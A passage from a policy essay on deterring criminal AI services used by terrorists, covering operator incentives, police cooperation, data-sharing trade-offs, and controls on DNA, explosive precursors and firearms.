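Longer prison sentences would do little to deter a seller who cannot tell which customers are violent. In the earlier example, doubling the sentence would raise the operator's expected cost from one cent per customer to two. A seller who recognises a terrorist and weighs the risk already has enough reason to refuse a $20 sale. Doubling the chance of being caught would have the same effect on the expected cost, but criminologists generally find that raising this chance deters people better than longer sentences do.

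Laws that punish only knowing help also give operators a reason not to look. An operator who reads conversations to weed out bomb-makers acquires the knowledge a prosecutor needs to prove, so deleting everything is safer. Courts could partly correct this by being more lenient with operators who had blocked questions about weapons, which might make a cheap AI filter worth installing even on a criminal service. Many people would dislike rewarding a fraudster for this, but courts already reward criminals who inform on each other.

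Getting sellers to report a customer is harder than getting them to refuse one, because a report draws attention to their own crimes. In Britain anyone who withholds information that they know or believe could help prevent an act of terrorism commits an offence unless they have a reasonable excuse. The threat of prosecution means little to someone already hiding from the police. Anonymous tip lines and rewards seem more promising, although a seller could use them to get rid of a competitor.

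Criminals have sometimes turned away business that attracted too much attention. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supply line, in May 2021, leading forums restricted ransomware advertising and several prominent groups became less visible. A massacre linked to a criminal AI service might provoke a similar reaction. However, LockBit kept giving interviews after the pipeline attack and became the largest ransomware group. A seller who accepts customers that most others refuse can charge them more.

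### Cybercrime and counterterrorism units

Cybercrime and counterterrorism units may each have only part of the evidence. Cybercrime officers who seize an AI service get accounts, payment records and perhaps the customers' questions, but may not recognise a terrorism suspect among the customers. Counterterrorism officers who find a subscription to such a service on a suspect's laptop may not know that colleagues have been watching the seller for months.

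UNICRI and UNOCT recommend formal frameworks for counterterrorism units, cybercrime investigators and technical specialists to cooperate and share expertise. They also want agencies to have clear legal mandates and strong human-rights safeguards, since most of these investigations involve personal data. Cooperation would be worthwhile even if terrorists were not already buying hacking services, because comparing the records of a seized service with existing terrorism investigations takes little effort.

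Some offenders already commit crimes that different police units handle, so a unit that investigates only hackers or only extremists would see only part of what they do. Europol describes The Com, an online network in which hacking, extortion and the sexual exploitation of children overlap with murder and violent extremism. Some members of well-known hacking groups appear to use its channels.

Sharing everything from a seized AI service would be a mistake. Suppose the service had 4,000 users, one of whom was planning an attack, and a search of their conversations flagged every real plotter and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 41 people, 40 of whom were not planning anything. Some would be novelists or researchers, and they could stay on a terrorism database for years if the records were handled carelessly. Police could reduce the harm by comparing account details first, disclosing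 only the matches, and requiring a warrant before anyone read the conversations.

A similar conflict arises over how long companies keep data. Europol complains that records have often been deleted by the time investigators ask for them, and wants common retention rules across service providers. Longer retention would help police trace a violent buyer after an attack. But companies would also be storing information about millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and criminals could steal it.

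### Supplies that a chatbot cannot send

An attacker with perfect instructions still needs materials to carry them out. Controls on supplies work the same way whether the instructions came from a rented model, an ally or a library book.

The earlier example of a physical attack assumed a 50 per cent chance of getting materials, and perfect advice raised the chance of success from 2 to 5 per cent. If controls cut the chance of getting materials to 10 per cent, the chance of success falls to 1 per cent even with perfect advice. If the group also hires a specialist, it falls from 20 per cent to 4. AI can't make a careful supplier send the goods, but it could weaken this protection by helping a buyer find careless ones.

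Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In 2024 the United States published a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy only from suppliers that screen, and Britain issued voluntary guidance. A White House order of May 2025 called for the American framework to be revised. Voluntary screening leaves a gap, because a supplier that skips the checks can be cheaper and faster. Screening software also needs updating as AI improves. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that screening tools had missed some toxins redesigned by AI, and that updated versions caught most of them.

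These checks burden legitimate scientists, who may wait longer for orders and may not want a supplier to examine unpublished research. That burden seems modest compared with the harm one successful biological attack could do. Checking the customer's identity matters as much as checking the sequence, since a legitimate laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

For explosives, EU rules that took effect in 2021 bar members of the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. A report could expose a plot even if the buyer did all the research on a private computer. But a buyer with a convincing business can avoid suspicion, as Aum Shinrikyo did when it ordered chemicals through its own companies. The rules also mean that farmers and small firms have to explain purchases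 that nobody used to question. The main American programme for protecting high-risk chemical sites lapsed in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew it.

Gun controls can close off one source of guns but can't remove those already in circulation. After the 2015 Paris attacks, the EU adopted common standards for permanently disabling firearms, so that people could no longer restore them, as someone had done with Amedy Coulibaly's weapons. These standards do less to stop the use of stolen and homemade guns, which some right-wing extremists in Europe have used instead.

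Knives and cars are too ordinary to control in this way. An attack on a computer network requires no delivery, so a group that rents a capable hacking model never deals with a supplier who might ask what the order is for.
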